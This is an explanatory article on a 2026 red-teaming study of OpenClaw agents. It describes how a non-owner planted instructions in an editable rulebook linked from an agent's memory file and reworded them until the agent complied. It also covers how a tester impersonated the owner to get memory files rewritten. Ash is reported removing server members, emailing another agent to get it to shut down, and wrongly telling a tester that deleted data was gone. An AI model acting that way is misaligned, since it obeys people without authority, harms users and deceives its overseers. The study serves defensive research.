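# Instructions planted in OpenClaw agents' memory files: the February 2026 red-teaming finding

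## What was the February 2026 study, and what is an OpenClaw agent?

In February 2026 a researcher persuaded an AI agent named Ash to save a link in its long-term memory file to a rulebook that the researcher could still edit. He later added instructions to the rulebook, and Ash followed them by removing people from a chat server and trying to get other agents to shut down. Ash initially refused roughly half the time, but eventually complied after he reworded the instructions.

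The episode comes from a red-teaming study, in which people attack a system with its operators' consent to find its weak points. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes sixteen cases, most of them from a two-week period in which twenty researchers tried to break six agents. All six ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that gives a language model tools and lasting memory.

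### From chatbot to agent

A language model takes in text and produces more text. In a plain chatbot, that text goes to a person, who decides what to do with it. An agent is a language model connected to tools and memory so that it can act over many steps. If someone asks an agent to summarize the morning's email, the model writes a command to list the inbox. Ordinary software runs the command and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes another command to open the first message, and the loop continues until the model writes a reply instead of a command. No person checks these steps unless the software asks for approval.

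Misunderstandings are therefore more serious with an agent than with a chatbot. Christoph Riedl, a Northeastern University professor and co-author of the study, said in Northeastern Global News' *They wanted to put autonomous AI to the test* that a user can rephrase a request ChatGPT misunderstands, but rephrasing does not fix the problem once an agent has done something in the real world.

The model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. It works only from its context window, the text available to it when it produces its next output. The window holds a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenClaw's documentation page *Context* lists what goes into the window: OpenClaw's own rules and tool descriptions, certain files, the conversation so far, and whatever the tools have returned, such as the contents of a document the agent has opened.

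"The conversation so far" covers only the current session, which is one continuous conversation history. A new session starts without that history. By default, OpenClaw puts all of an agent's direct messages in one main session and gives each group chat its own. Someone who persuades an agent to promise something in one group chat cannot count on that promise in another, unless it was recorded in a file.

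### What OpenClaw provides

OpenClaw came out in November 2025, according to Krebs on Security (2026), and has also been called ClawdBot and Moltbot. People run it on their own computer or on a rented server. Its core is a gateway, a program that links chat apps such as Discord, WhatsApp and Telegram to the user's chosen language model. The founder, Peter Steinberger, joined OpenAI and announced that the project would move to a foundation, as The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email* reported. The nonprofit OpenClaw Foundation now develops the software.

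What makes one OpenClaw agent different from another is mostly a folder of plain text documents, its workspace files, which hold its operating instructions, identity and memory. The Northeastern group that ran the study explains the main ones in Bau Lab's *Self-Adapting AI Agents on OpenClaw*:

- AGENTS.md is the operating manual. It covers when to speak, how to behave in group chats and which safety rules apply.
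- SOUL.md describes the agent's personality, values and style of communication.
- MEMORY.md is the curated long-term memory, where the agent keeps what it should retain across sessions.
- A separate folder contains dated logs, the rough notes from which the agent picks out material for MEMORY.md.

Other files record the agent's name, facts about its user and notes on its tools. Their contents are loaded back into the context window in later sessions, so an agent can continue work that its model has no other record of.

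The agent can edit all of these files, including its own operating instructions. This is intentional, so that an owner can ask for shorter emails in chat and the agent can save that preference without anyone changing code. But the agent can also write a stranger's proposals into these files, which shape its later behavior.

OpenClaw can also start an agent without a new message, through a heartbeat or a cron job. The heartbeat is a prompt that the gateway sends every 30 minutes by default, telling the agent to go through a checklist and deal with anything that needs attention. A cron job is a task scheduled for a particular time. Neither played a large part in the study, where people started most of the agents' actions. Shapira and colleagues were surprised that the agents usually asked for detailed instructions even when told to act on their own. Scheduled tasks also failed often until the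 team upgraded OpenClaw on February 10.

The team places the agents at L2 on co-author Reuth Mirsky's scale of autonomy, which runs from L0 (none) to L5 (full). An L2 agent can carry out well-defined tasks, such as sending an email or running a command, but does not reliably recognize when a task is beyond it and a human should take over.

The February results describe an early version of OpenClaw. A major update has since changed its memory, security and collaboration features, among others, as InfoQ reported in September in *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026).

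### Owners, non-owners and prompt injection

An agent's owner is the person who sets it up and has authority over it. A non-owner is anyone else who communicates with it. Non-owners in this study could make legitimate requests, since the agents had instructions to help any researcher who asked. The agent had to distinguish proper requests, such as downloading a paper, from improper ones, such as letting a non-owner decide who could stay on the owner's chat server. It also had to work out who was speaking, since anyone can choose a display name.

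That job is hard for a language model because the owner's instructions, a stranger's message and the contents of a web page all arrive in its context window as text. Prompt injection exploits this with text that gets a model to follow instructions from someone without the authority to give them. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* treats it as a form of social engineering, which also includes phishing emails.

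Indirect prompt injection is prompt injection through material the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a linked document. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives an everyday example. A recruiter asks a model to score a CV against a job's requirements. The applicant has hidden a line of text in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The model receives the recruiter's request and the CV together, and may act on the applicant's line as if it had come from the recruiter. The applicant can do this without access to the recruiter's system because the system will read the CV.

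Ash's rulebook was a document of this kind. A recruiter's model would normally read a CV once, but Ash's memory file kept a pointer to the rulebook, so the agent could reread it in later sessions, after the text had changed.

### How the team set up the test

The project started in Northeastern's Bau Lab and was originally meant to be a fun weekend experiment. Shapira et al. write on the project's website that setup began on January 28, 2026, testers got access to the agents on February 2, and the experiment ended on February 17. One of the sixteen cases came slightly after that.

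| Agent | Language model | Owner | Discord server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | Kimi K2.5 | Chris | Chris's |
| Flux | Kimi K2.5 | Chris | Chris's |
| Jarvis | Kimi K2.5 | "Danny", a fictional person | Chris's |
| Quinn | Kimi K2.5 | Avery | Chris's |
| Doug | Claude Opus 4.6 | Andy | Andy's |
| Mira | Claude Opus 4.6 | Andy | Andy's |

Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which means anyone can download and run it. Claude Opus 4.6 is a proprietary model from Anthropic. The team picked both for their strength at coding and general agent work.

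Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer on a rented server, with 20 gigabytes of persistent storage. This kept the agents off the researchers' personal computers, where an OpenClaw agent would by default have access to every local file and password. On its own machine, each agent had unrestricted access to the shell, the text interface through which a program can install software, run code or delete files. Some agents also had administrator rights. The team placed no limits on tool use and let the agents change any workspace file. People and agents talked mainly on Discord, a group chat service. The agents also had email accounts, which took a lot of human help to set up.

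Parts of this setup departed from OpenClaw's defaults, and the whole went against the project's security advice that an agent should not serve many users or take direct messages from untrusted people. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and call the result "a homebrewed multi-agent & multi-user system."

Testing began with a small exercise in which the team gave the agents the names of lab members and told them to find each person's address and send a greeting. After that, anyone in the lab and interested collaborators could talk to the agents and try to break them by any means. Some testers pretended to be an agent's owner, some applied emotional pressure, and others tried to use up storage and computing time or plant instructions in documents. Shapira and colleagues said they aimed to establish that serious weaknesses exist, and they did not try to estimate how often the weaknesses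 occur.

The paper presents eleven main case studies and five more in which an attack failed or an agent behaved better than the testers had expected. The project website divides the same sixteen into ten vulnerabilities and six examples of safe behavior, because one of the main eleven is a case of two agents cooperating usefully. Among the failures, agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, gave away private information, and reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. Among the successes, agents declined to forge an email sender's address and to tamper with stored data. The agent Ash appears in both groups. Here, as in the paper, words such as "refused" are shorthand for what an agent visibly did and wrote, and imply nothing about an inner life.

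### Who carried it out

The paper has 38 authors, nearly twice the number of people who tested the agents. In the first version, dated February 23, 2026, 17 authors list Northeastern University as their affiliation. They include the first two, Natalie Shapira and Chris Wendler, and the last, David Bau, after whom the lab is named. The others come from eleven other institutions or worked independently. Negev Taglicht, who carried out the rulebook attack on Ash, is one of the independent researchers.

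Northeastern led and hosted the project, but some coverage gave a different impression. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When AI Agents Go Rogue in Real World Tests* credited researchers from "top US universities, including MIT, Stanford and Harvard." Those three are among the affiliations, but they account for five authors (two at Harvard, two at MIT and one at Stanford), so "Harvard–Stanford–MIT study" is a misleading name.

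The team also published a web version of the paper that links many of its claims to the Discord conversations and the agents' session logs. Wendler built it in about eight hours, partly to check the paper's accuracy, using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to go through the logs and match them to the case studies. The web text now differs from the first version in several places. For example, the February 23 text describes Ash as complying readily with the planted instructions, and only the revised text mentions the agent's refusals.

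## How were the instructions planted, and what did the agent do?

On February 11, 2026, Negev Taglicht proposed to Ash that they write a constitution together, a formal set of rules for how Ash would manage the Discord server. Taglicht did not own Ash, and according to Shapira and colleagues, Ash's owner, Chris, had no part in the proposal. They present the episode as Case Study 10, a test of whether someone without authority over an agent could keep control of it through a document he could edit from outside.

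Ash took up the idea. The constitution was a GitHub Gist, a page of text on the code-hosting site GitHub. Anyone with the link can read a gist, but only the account that created it can edit it, and the link stays the same when the text changes. Taglicht could still edit this one, and Ash saved the link in its memory file.

Ash therefore stored a link to the instructions it later followed. The harmful ones had not yet been written when Ash saved the link, so anyone who checked the memory file at that point would have found a link to server rules that Ash had helped write. To find out what Ash might do next, they would have had to open the gist and reread it after every edit. Taglicht could change Ash's rules by editing the gist, without access to Ash's files, and Shapira and colleagues describe his edits as undetected.

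An edit did nothing until Ash read it. In the published account, Ash acted on the new text after a reminder in chat to read the constitution and act accordingly that day. Shapira and her co-authors do not describe Ash opening the constitution on a schedule or following a rule that nobody had mentioned. The attack thus combined a harmful instruction in the document with a harmless-looking request in the Discord channel, and a person reading only the channel would have seen only the request.

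### The three holidays

Taglicht added most of his instructions to the constitution as "holidays" rather than plain rules. On these days, the document told Ash to behave in a particular way. Shapira and colleagues explain that he chose this format because it could prescribe almost any behavior, and because a special day with its own customs was less likely to arouse suspicion than a direct order. They compare the trick to a known method of deception, hiding information among background messages. Here the background would be the ordinary rules around the holidays.

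The most aggressive holiday in the constitution was Agents' Security Test Day, when Ash was supposed to manipulate other agents into shutting down. Ash responded by emailing Flux. The team labeled one of Ash's session logs as containing six manipulative emails, and the paper includes a screenshot of one. According to The Decoder's description of the screenshot, Ash tries to get Flux to reveal its shutdown procedure. Chris owned both agents, so a stranger's document had led one of his agents to act against the other. Flux had shell access, so it could probably have stopped its own software if the emails had persuaded it.

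Shapira and colleagues write only of an "attempt" and do not report how Flux answered or whether it shut down. On the project website, they list Flux under a single case study, an earlier experiment in which it and Ash relayed messages to each other. Flux most likely kept running, since a team looking for vulnerabilities would have had good reason to report a successful shutdown. The case is good evidence that Ash would send such messages, but it provides no evidence that they worked. The paper also refers to "other agents," but Flux is the only recipient it names.

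The Agents Holiday was much milder. It told Ash to speak to different users in different styles, such as the voice of a movie trailer or pirate jargon. The styles were harmless, but the holiday still let a non-owner decide how Ash addressed particular people on someone else's server. The case study includes no examples of the resulting messages. Shapira and colleagues state generally that Ash eventually complied in all cases, which implies that it observed this holiday.

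On Agents & Humans Relay Day, agents could talk only with humans and humans only with agents, so one person could reach another only through an agent. The holiday also let agents send professional emails on request without getting permission. This loosened a check the team had relied on, in which agents normally answered routine emails themselves but took unusual or suspicious ones to their owners on Discord.

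Of the planted instructions that could cause harm, the relay day has the least evidence behind it, and it is hard to tell what came of it. In their summary of the case, Shapira and colleagues list "sending unauthorized emails" among Ash's actions. They do not connect those emails to a particular holiday, and the phrase could equally refer to the six messages to Flux. They give no recipients, number or contents for any emails Ash sent under the relay rule, and they report no consequences for anyone who might have received them.

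### The list of banned members

Taglicht also planted a table of "banned members" in the constitution. It listed people on the server with a reason for each ban, such as violence or a privacy violation. Shapira and colleagues call these reasons "alleged" and do not describe Ash checking them with Chris or the people accused. When Taglicht asked Ash to enforce the bans, Ash removed members from the server, including Natalie Shapira, the study's first author.

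This is the clearest harm in the case. Ash had the technical permission to remove people from the server by itself, while the emails to Flux could succeed only if Flux cooperated. Taglicht asked Ash to enforce the bans "as the server owner," which most likely refers to Ash's own role. In a separate case study, a different tester pressed Ash to leave the server until Chris, Ash's owner, stepped in. Chris told Ash, "This is your server," and said it should kick out whoever wanted it gone. But as far as the published account shows, Chris had not approved this list.

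Shapira and colleagues do not report how many people Ash removed or how long they were gone. A member kicked from a Discord server can rejoin with a new invitation, but a banned member cannot return until someone lifts the ban. The team's log labels use both words. Shapira, at least, was evidently back within about a week, because a Discord log dated February 19 is labeled as another test she ran on Ash.

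The labels also leave it unclear whether the bans depended on Ash's memory file. They date both the pitch and the bans to February 11 and place them in two different Discord channels. By default those would be separate sessions, and Ash would have needed its memory file to connect them. However, the team's label for one of Ash's session logs mentions both the "constitution injection" and the kicks, which suggests that both happened in a single session. If so, Ash may already have had the constitution in its context window when it removed people, without using its memory file.

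The bans alone are therefore weak evidence that the instructions survived between conversations. Shapira and colleagues do say that the constitution served to share information across sessions and, elsewhere, that the injected instructions persisted between sessions. They give no dates for the holidays, so the order of events is also uncertain. They describe the holidays before the bans, but Ash may have removed people first.

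### Refusals and rewording

Roughly half the time, Ash refused to do what the constitution prescribed when it got a reminder about a holiday. Taglicht then reworded the instruction in the gist and tried again, sometimes using what Ash had written in its refusal. According to Shapira and colleagues, Ash eventually complied in all cases.

"Half the time" and "all cases" are consistent because the first is a share of attempts and the second refers to instructions, each of which Taglicht could try repeatedly. If, hypothetically, each of the three holidays had taken two attempts, Ash would have refused three times out of six and still ended up observing every holiday.

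The team did not publish the number of attempts or break the refusals down by holiday. Ash might have refused the shutdown emails several times and started talking like a pirate at the first request, or the refusals might have been spread evenly. The refusals would be much more reassuring if Ash balked mainly at harmful instructions than if it balked at random, because selective refusals would show some ability to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones, even if a persistent attacker could wear the agent down.

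Shapira and colleagues write that Ash's response depended on how Taglicht formulated an instruction and "not solely on the behavior required." Ash could therefore refuse a behavior when the instruction was worded one way and carry it out when it was worded another way. The behavior itself may also have had some influence, as "solely" implies.

The refusals also helped Taglicht, because an agent that explains why it won't do something gives the other person a hint about what to change. Taglicht could then revise the document and ask Ash to read it again, and the study describes no limit on how often he could do this. The study also doesn't mention Ash reporting the rejected instructions to Chris, who could have deleted the link from the memory file.

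In the summary at the top of the case study, Shapira and colleagues apply the rate of "roughly half the time" to everything Ash did, including the removals from the server and the sharing of the constitution with other agents. The detailed account below it is more reliable. It describes refusals only for the holidays and mentions no refusal to enforce the bans. Taglicht had not instructed Ash to share the constitution, so it makes little sense to count that as compliance.

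### How the link reached Jarvis

Other agents on the server heard about the constitution and asked Ash about it. Ash sent them the link and explained what the document meant. A screenshot in the paper shows Ash doing this with Jarvis, an agent with a different owner. Shapira and colleagues describe the sharing as unprompted. Ash was answering the other agents' questions, but neither the Discord messages nor the constitution told it to share the link.

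Sharing a link was riskier than pasting the text would have been. Another agent or its owner could have read a pasted copy once and judged the rules, since the copy would not change, but Taglicht could keep editing the linked document. Even if the constitution was still harmless when Jarvis received it, an agent that saved the link could have picked up a holiday that Taglicht added a week later.

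Shapira and colleagues conclude that Ash extended the attacker's "control surface" to a second agent. That fairly describes what Taglicht could now try, but there is no report that Jarvis saved the link, opened the gist or followed anything in it. On the project website, Shapira and colleagues list Jarvis under two other case studies, both about private information in its owner's email, but not this one. They also cite the constitution attack there to support a broader warning that a weakness in one agent may spread automatically to others connected to it, although the only spread documented in this case is that Ash sent Jarvis a link.

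Ash had been more cautious on February 10, the day before the constitution pitch, when a tester named Sam openly asked it to post a fake system announcement with hidden commands for any agent that read it. Ash decoded the hidden text and refused. It later passed along the constitution, which provided a channel for instructions, without being asked.

### How the published account changed

The February version of the paper gives much of the same account, including the saved link, the three holidays, the banned members and the exchange with Jarvis. The main difference is that it omits Ash's refusals and the rewording that followed them.

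The two versions also word the reminder differently. In the first, the person asks whether Ash knows what day it is and tells it to check the constitution. A reader could conclude that Ash went from looking up a date to manipulating another agent without anyone asking it to act. In the revised version, the person in the chat asks Ash to read the constitution and act accordingly, but doesn't name the harmful behavior.

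Shapira and colleagues also softened their interpretation. In the February text, they attributed the failure to Ash "lacking the option" to reason about its rules or notice that a non-owner was changing them. They now write that an "insufficient ability" to do so "potentially" causes an agent to act against its owner's interests. The new phrasing fits the evidence better, since an agent with no ability to question its rules would be unlikely to refuse half the time.

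The correction may have come from the team's check of the paper against its logs. Shapira and colleagues set up a public page for changes proposed from that check, each with supporting evidence from Discord or the agents' sessions. They mark whether a claim in the paper conflicts with the logs or is only imprecisely worded, and readers can discuss and vote on each proposal.

Shorter accounts still leave out the refusals. The Decoder reported only that Ash followed the instructions, and the summary by Shapira and colleagues on the project website doesn't mention the refusals either. The revised paper is more credible on this point than those accounts or the February text because it is more specific about what happened between the reminder and the result. The added detail also makes the attack look harder than it did in the team's first account, and researchers reporting a vulnerability would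 have no obvious motive to invent that.

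## Why did the planted instructions outlast the conversation?

Taglicht's instructions could outlast the conversation because Ash had saved a link to them in a file, and an OpenClaw agent keeps its files when a conversation ends. The attack did not change the language model, Kimi K2.5, which also powered Flux, Jarvis and Quinn. Those agents would have had no information about the instructions unless someone mentioned them or sent the link.

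Shapira and colleagues compare the case to research by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who found that deceptive behavior in a model can survive safety training. The comparison is loose because Hubinger's team had trained the behavior into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, where nobody can simply find and delete it. Ash's link was text in a file, and Chris could have deleted it if he had known it was there and what it led to.

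### How saved text gets back to the model

Each time an OpenClaw agent takes a turn, such as answering a message, the software assembles a new input for the model. Shapira and colleagues use the official documentation to describe what that input contained in version 2026.2.9. The team upgraded OpenClaw on February 10, the day before Taglicht proposed the constitution, so Ash was most likely running this version during the attack.

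| Where the text is | How it reaches the model in version 2026.2.9 |
|---|---|
| AGENTS.md (operating manual), SOUL.md (personality), IDENTITY.md (name), USER.md (facts about the user), TOOLS.md (notes on tools), HEARTBEAT.md (checklist for scheduled check-ins) | OpenClaw adds them on every turn |
| MEMORY.md (curated long-term memory) | OpenClaw adds it on every turn in private sessions, but never in group chats |
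| Daily logs | The agent opens today's and yesterday's because AGENTS.md tells it to |
| Older logs and other notes in memory | The agent finds them with a search tool |
| A web page or document that a file links to | The agent has to open the link |

OpenClaw skips blank files and cuts off long ones, by default at 20,000 characters each. That is a little over 3,000 words of English, which leaves plenty of room for planted text, and a link needs only a line. The model receives the files in the top row without having to look them up. A sentence in AGENTS.md is in the context window for every message from every person, whether or not it is relevant.

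MEMORY.md has a tighter rule to protect privacy. Clawdbot's *AGENTS.md*, an older copy of the operating manual that new agents start with, explains that the file contains personal details that strangers in a group chat should not see. But an agent like Ash, which could change any of its files, could technically write to MEMORY.md while talking to a stranger in a group channel. The rule would not stop OpenClaw from then loading the stranger's text in private sessions, which by default include the owner's direct messages.

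The daily logs are less certain to be loaded into a new session. OpenClaw's documentation described the two most recent logs as read at the start of a session, but did not list them among the files the software loads automatically. Shapira and colleagues conclude that loading them probably depends on the agent following its manual, though they could not confirm this from the source code. If they are right, an agent that skips this step starts work without its recent notes. Even an agent that follows the manual will not load Monday's log at the start of a Wednesday session, though the search tool can still find it on disk by exact words or similar meaning.

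Text can also get into memory without anyone asking the agent to remember it. When a long conversation fills the context window, OpenClaw compresses the older part into a summary. Shortly before compressing, it runs a turn hidden from the user that prompts the agent to write down anything important. This happens by default, once per compression, unless the agent isn't allowed to write to its workspace. The agent chooses what to save, so it could turn a stranger's passing instruction into a lasting note. Nothing in the published account suggests that the constitution got into Ash's memory this way.

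OpenClaw has since changed some of these rules. A later documentation page, *System prompt*, lists default limits of 12,000 characters per file and 60,000 for all the files together. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, OpenClaw now leaves a memory file out of the automatic input if its records mark the file as untrusted.

### What a new session forgets and keeps

Early on February 6, a tester named Aditya had a long exchange with Ash in a group channel about missing emails. About eight hours later, he asked Ash in a private channel whether it remembered the conversation. Ash did not. "I wake up fresh each session," it wrote, adding that it kept only what was in its memory files. This was accurate, but Ash was probably repeating its instructions rather than describing something it had worked out, since Clawdbot's manual contains almost the same sentence.

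Aditya then pasted in a transcript of the earlier conversation. Ash accepted it as a record of what it had said and apologized for its mistakes. The transcript was genuine, but Ash had no memory to compare it with, and in the exchange that Shapira and colleagues published, Ash did not try to verify it. Ash might have accepted a doctored transcript too.

Another case shows the opposite problem, where an agent deletes something from its files but still has it in the conversation. Ash had published researchers' names without their consent, and a tester named Alex demanded that it remove them from its memory. Ash deleted the names from its files and assured Alex that "the record is gone." But a second tester, Adam, noticed that Ash had acknowledged knowing Alex in a separate private conversation. The names were still in the current session's history. Ash correctly explained the difference between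 its files and its session, but by then the explanation looked like an excuse.

Ash had also offered to show Alex a comparison of the file before and after the deletion, so the old text must also have survived in the file's version history. Likewise, if an owner deletes a planted instruction from MEMORY.md, the agent can keep following it until the session ends, and can find it again if it looks through old versions of its files.

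Agents also lose useful lessons between sessions. On February 3, Natalie Shapira separately asked Doug and Mira, the two agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, to move a file. Mira did it and Doug refused. When the two agents discussed the requests, Doug warned that they looked like social engineering, and Mira announced a "lesson learned" and promised to stop complying with such requests from Shapira. But Shapira and colleagues could not find a lasting record of the new policy in Mira's memory files. If Mira never wrote one, it lost the lesson when the session ended.

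The operating manual is supposed to prevent this. Clawdbot's copy includes an instruction to record lessons in a file and a warning that "mental notes" do not survive a restart. Mira's manual may have differed, but if it had these lines, Mira did not follow them. Agents can lose their suspicions in the same way. Ash once caught a tester who had changed his display name to "Chris," but had no record of this when the same person opened a new private channel.

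Taglicht's link ended up in a file, while Mira's resolution to be more careful apparently did not. Two incidents involving different models are too few to show that agents save harmful material more readily than protective material. But they show that an agent can say it has learned something without saving it, and can save something that works against its owner.

### One write, many reads

An attacker using ordinary prompt injection has to get the text in front of the agent every time, but one who plants it in the agent's memory has to succeed only once, because the agent's own software brings the text back. OpenClaw's *Memory architecture*, which covers a later version, describes the attacker's aim as "plant an instruction once, have it re-injected forever." In February, a single entry could come back many times, but "forever" is an overstatement, because a note in a daily log dropped out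 of the routine reading after two days and anyone with access to the files could delete an entry.

*How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026), a dashboard on the Agents of Chaos project website, counts 335 sessions for Ash, Doug and Mira over 22 days. Ash had 48 of them on February 4, so a line in its AGENTS.md could have entered 48 separate conversations that day. In the same period, the three agents made 707 edits to Markdown files, the plain-text format that OpenClaw uses for its workspace. The dashboard's introduction calls these 707 files, but the figure counts edits, which may include several to the same file.

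Only 71 of the edits were to MEMORY.md, about three a day across the three agents, which an owner could review. Reviewing every edit would have meant reading more than 30 a day, including essays and other documents that OpenClaw does not load automatically. The dashboard places 77 edits in sessions connected to a case study, but its totals don't show which text came from owners and which came from other people.

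An agent may need little persuasion to make the first write. Clawdbot's manual tells the agent to update a file when "someone" asks it to remember something, and does not say that this must be the owner. If Ash's manual had the same line, Ash was close to following its instructions when it saved a link for Taglicht. Clawdbot's manual also suggests that the agent review its recent logs every few days and move whatever seems significant into MEMORY.md. A stranger's suggestion could therefore move from a log that the agent opens for two days to a file that OpenClaw loads for months.

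When the agent later reads a suggestion in its memory file, it may have no good way to tell who made it. In a live conversation, each message comes with a sender, and Discord gives every account an ID that stays the same when the display name changes. A memory file is plain text, and OpenClaw loads the owner's wishes together with any rules a stranger has planted there. The agent can note where an entry came from, but it might leave the note out or get it wrong, and a false note looks the same as a true one.

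The developers were still working on this half a year later. OpenClaw's *Memory provenance plan* (2026), which the project accepted on August 25, notes that the software had the session's identity available when it wrote to memory, but did not store it in a form that anyone could query. The information survived only in places such as file paths and headings. Once a background process had merged entries from several sessions, nobody could reliably trace a piece of text to its source. The plan concerns a more elaborate memory system than the one Ash used, but the February version is unlikely to have kept better records.

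Even a perfect record of who saved what would not be enough when the saved item is a link. The record could show that Ash saved the address on February 11 at Taglicht's suggestion, but not what Taglicht wrote there afterward. On the project website, Shapira and colleagues argue that no improvement in the model will stop an agent from trusting a document it fetched from an address a user controls. This goes too far as a prediction about behavior, since Ash refused about half the time and a more capable model might refuse more often. But no model can tell from the text alone who last edited a page, or whether the page still matches what the agent originally agreed to.

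### Three ways to plant the same instruction

Suppose an office agent writes a weekly report for its owner. An outsider wants the agent to send him a copy, and he controls a web page that the agent reads on Monday. The agent starts new sessions on Wednesday and Friday, and what it does in them depends on what it saved.

| | Ordinary injection | Copied instruction | Saved link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The agent reads the instruction on the page and saves nothing | The agent copies the instruction into MEMORY.md | The page contains only harmless tips, and the agent saves its address in MEMORY.md as a guide to writing reports |
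| Tuesday | The outsider edits the page, with no effect on the agent | The outsider edits the page, but the copy stays the same | The outsider adds the instruction to the page |
| Wednesday | The new session starts without the instruction | Monday's instruction loads with MEMORY.md | The address loads, and the agent finds the new instruction if it opens the page |
| What removes it | Ending the session | Deleting every saved copy and ending any session that has loaded one | Deleting every saved address and ending any session that has read the page |

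An ordinary injection is the easiest to remove. It comes back only if the agent reads the page again or saved a note about it before OpenClaw compressed the conversation. If the agent saved a note, the injection has become a copied instruction.

A copied instruction lasts longer, but the outsider cannot change it himself. If he later wants the report sent to a different address, he has to persuade the agent to edit its memory again. The owner also has a fair chance of catching the instruction, because anyone who opens MEMORY.md can read the same text the agent will read. Copied text can cause trouble even without an attacker. *Repository memory*, a set of teaching slides about the notes that coding agents keep, warns that a note can misdirect later work once the reason for it no longer applies.

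With a saved link, the outsider can change the instruction again on Thursday, in time for Friday's session, without touching the agent's memory after Monday. As with the constitution, an owner who checks the memory file and the linked page on Monday will find nothing wrong.

The link also has disadvantages for an attacker. The agent has to open it, a step that it may skip and that normally appears in the session log. The attack also fails if the page is unavailable. An administrator can block the address for every agent behind the same network filter, but has to track down copied instructions one file at a time. Blocking the address is more practical than taking the page down, since the page belongs to the attacker.

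An agent can also combine the two by summarizing the linked page in a daily log, where the summary will remain after the link is deleted. Deleting the link from Ash's memory would not have removed the copy that Ash had sent to Jarvis.

### Which file held the link?

Shapira and colleagues write only that Ash stored the link in "its memory file," without saying whether this was MEMORY.md, a daily log or something else. This matters because OpenClaw reloads each kind of file under different conditions.

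"Memory file" most naturally means MEMORY.md, but OpenClaw probably would not have loaded that file in the Discord server channels where Taglicht and Ash talked. Its documented rule is not to load MEMORY.md in group chats, and it would probably have treated those channels as group chats even if only a few people could see them. If the link was in a daily log, Ash would have routinely opened that log for two days at most. OpenClaw would have loaded AGENTS.md in every channel, but "memory file" would be an odd name for an operating manual.

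Taglicht's reminder asked Ash to read the constitution, which may have led Ash to search for the link, whichever of these files held it. An agent with a search tool and full access to its files can look up a document that someone mentions, and when Aditya asked about an earlier conversation, Ash replied that it would check its memory. If Ash did the same here, the link survived because it was in a file, but Ash used it again because Taglicht mentioned the document. That would be a weaker kind of persistence than automatic loading, since someone has to keep prompting the agent. This is an inference, because the case study does not describe what Ash did between receiving the reminder and reading the constitution.

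### Reminders and scheduled check-ins

OpenClaw's heartbeat could have replaced Taglicht's reminders. It prompts the agent to go through a checklist every half hour, or every hour with one type of Anthropic login. If nothing on the checklist needs attention, the agent answers with a fixed code that OpenClaw hides from the user. Otherwise the agent can act, for example by replying to an email or running a script. Owners can restrict heartbeats to certain hours.

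Heartbeats run in the agent's main session, where the documented rules allow MEMORY.md to load. An agent whose heartbeat checklist included rereading an outside rulebook could therefore pick up changes to that rulebook up to 48 times a day, without anyone in the chat asking. Cron jobs could do something similar at set times, in their own sessions.

The study does not show this happening with the constitution, only Ash acting after a person prompted it. Technical problems are an unlikely explanation, because the upgrade that fixed the failing cron jobs came the day before the pitch. Taglicht may never have tried to schedule anything. Shapira and colleagues observed throughout the study that agents rarely set up cron jobs unless their owner told them to, so Ash was unlikely to do so unprompted.

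Shapira and colleagues also describe continuity between sessions as "fairly unreliable" in their experiments. An agent could fail to retrieve a planted link, just as it could fail to retrieve its owner's preferences, because it did not open the right log or its search missed the entry. The team does not report how many later sessions read the constitution, or how long after Taglicht's proposal the last one did. The main experiment ended on February 17, six days after the proposal, so it could have shown the instructions lasting for days, but not for weeks or months.

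## What happened when an attacker had the memory files rewritten directly?

In the study's second case of memory tampering, a tester pretended to be Ash's owner and got the agent to replace the contents of its workspace files, including its own name. Taglicht's attack had only required Ash to save a link. Shapira and colleagues, who don't identify the tester, present this as Case Study 8, a test of whether copying an owner's name is enough to get the owner's privileges. Several researchers had tried and failed to pass as the owner before one of them succeeded.

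### One name, two channels

The tester first asked Ash repeatedly for sensitive information about other users, without impersonating anyone. Ash treated the requests as suspicious, stopped cooperating and said such matters should go to Chris. The tester then changed the account's display name to "Chris" and asked again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the account's Discord user ID had not changed and refused.

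The tester, still using the name "Chris," opened a new private channel with Ash, where Ash accepted the false identity. According to Shapira and colleagues, Ash relied mainly on the display name and the tone of the conversation, and made no further check.

In the first channel, Ash probably compared the ID on the new message with the ID on the earlier ones and saw that "Chris" was the person it had just turned down. It didn't need to know the real Chris's ID for that. The new channel had no earlier messages to compare, so the ID would have helped only if Ash already had the real Chris's ID. Shapira and colleagues suggest adding the owner's ID to the agent's standing instructions, which implies that Ash's instructions lacked it. If so, someone who arrived as "Chris" from the start might have fooled Ash in the first channel too.

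OpenClaw's own code has had related flaws. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 13 security advisories about outsiders being able to bypass lists of approved senders, which relied on sender details that can change. Those flaws were in the software that decides whose messages to accept, whereas in Ash's case the tester was allowed to send messages and the model misjudged who was writing.

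Ash could have preserved its suspicion by writing it down before the channel changed, for example in AGENTS.md. Shapira and colleagues write that in the new channel Ash had no access to its earlier warnings, so it had either not saved them or not looked them up.

### Deleted or overwritten?

In the new channel, Ash began to comply with requests that only an owner should make, such as shutting down the system. It is unclear whether Ash completed the shutdown. The case summary lists it among the requests Ash complied with, but a screenshot caption in the February version by Shapira and colleagues describes Ash only as starting to prepare one. Either way, the changes to Ash's files did more lasting damage.

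The accounts of those changes also differ. In the main text, the tester has Ash delete all its persistent Markdown files, including its memory, tool settings, character description and records of dealings with people. Another screenshot caption describes Ash as modifying the files, and Shapira and colleagues write on the project website that Ash overwrote them.

An agent whose files have been deleted starts its next session without a name or a history, which its owner would probably notice quickly, while an agent whose files have been overwritten starts with a false history and has little reason to doubt it. Overwriting fits the evidence better, at least for MEMORY.md, because the team has copies of the rewritten file, though Ash may have deleted the old text before writing the new.

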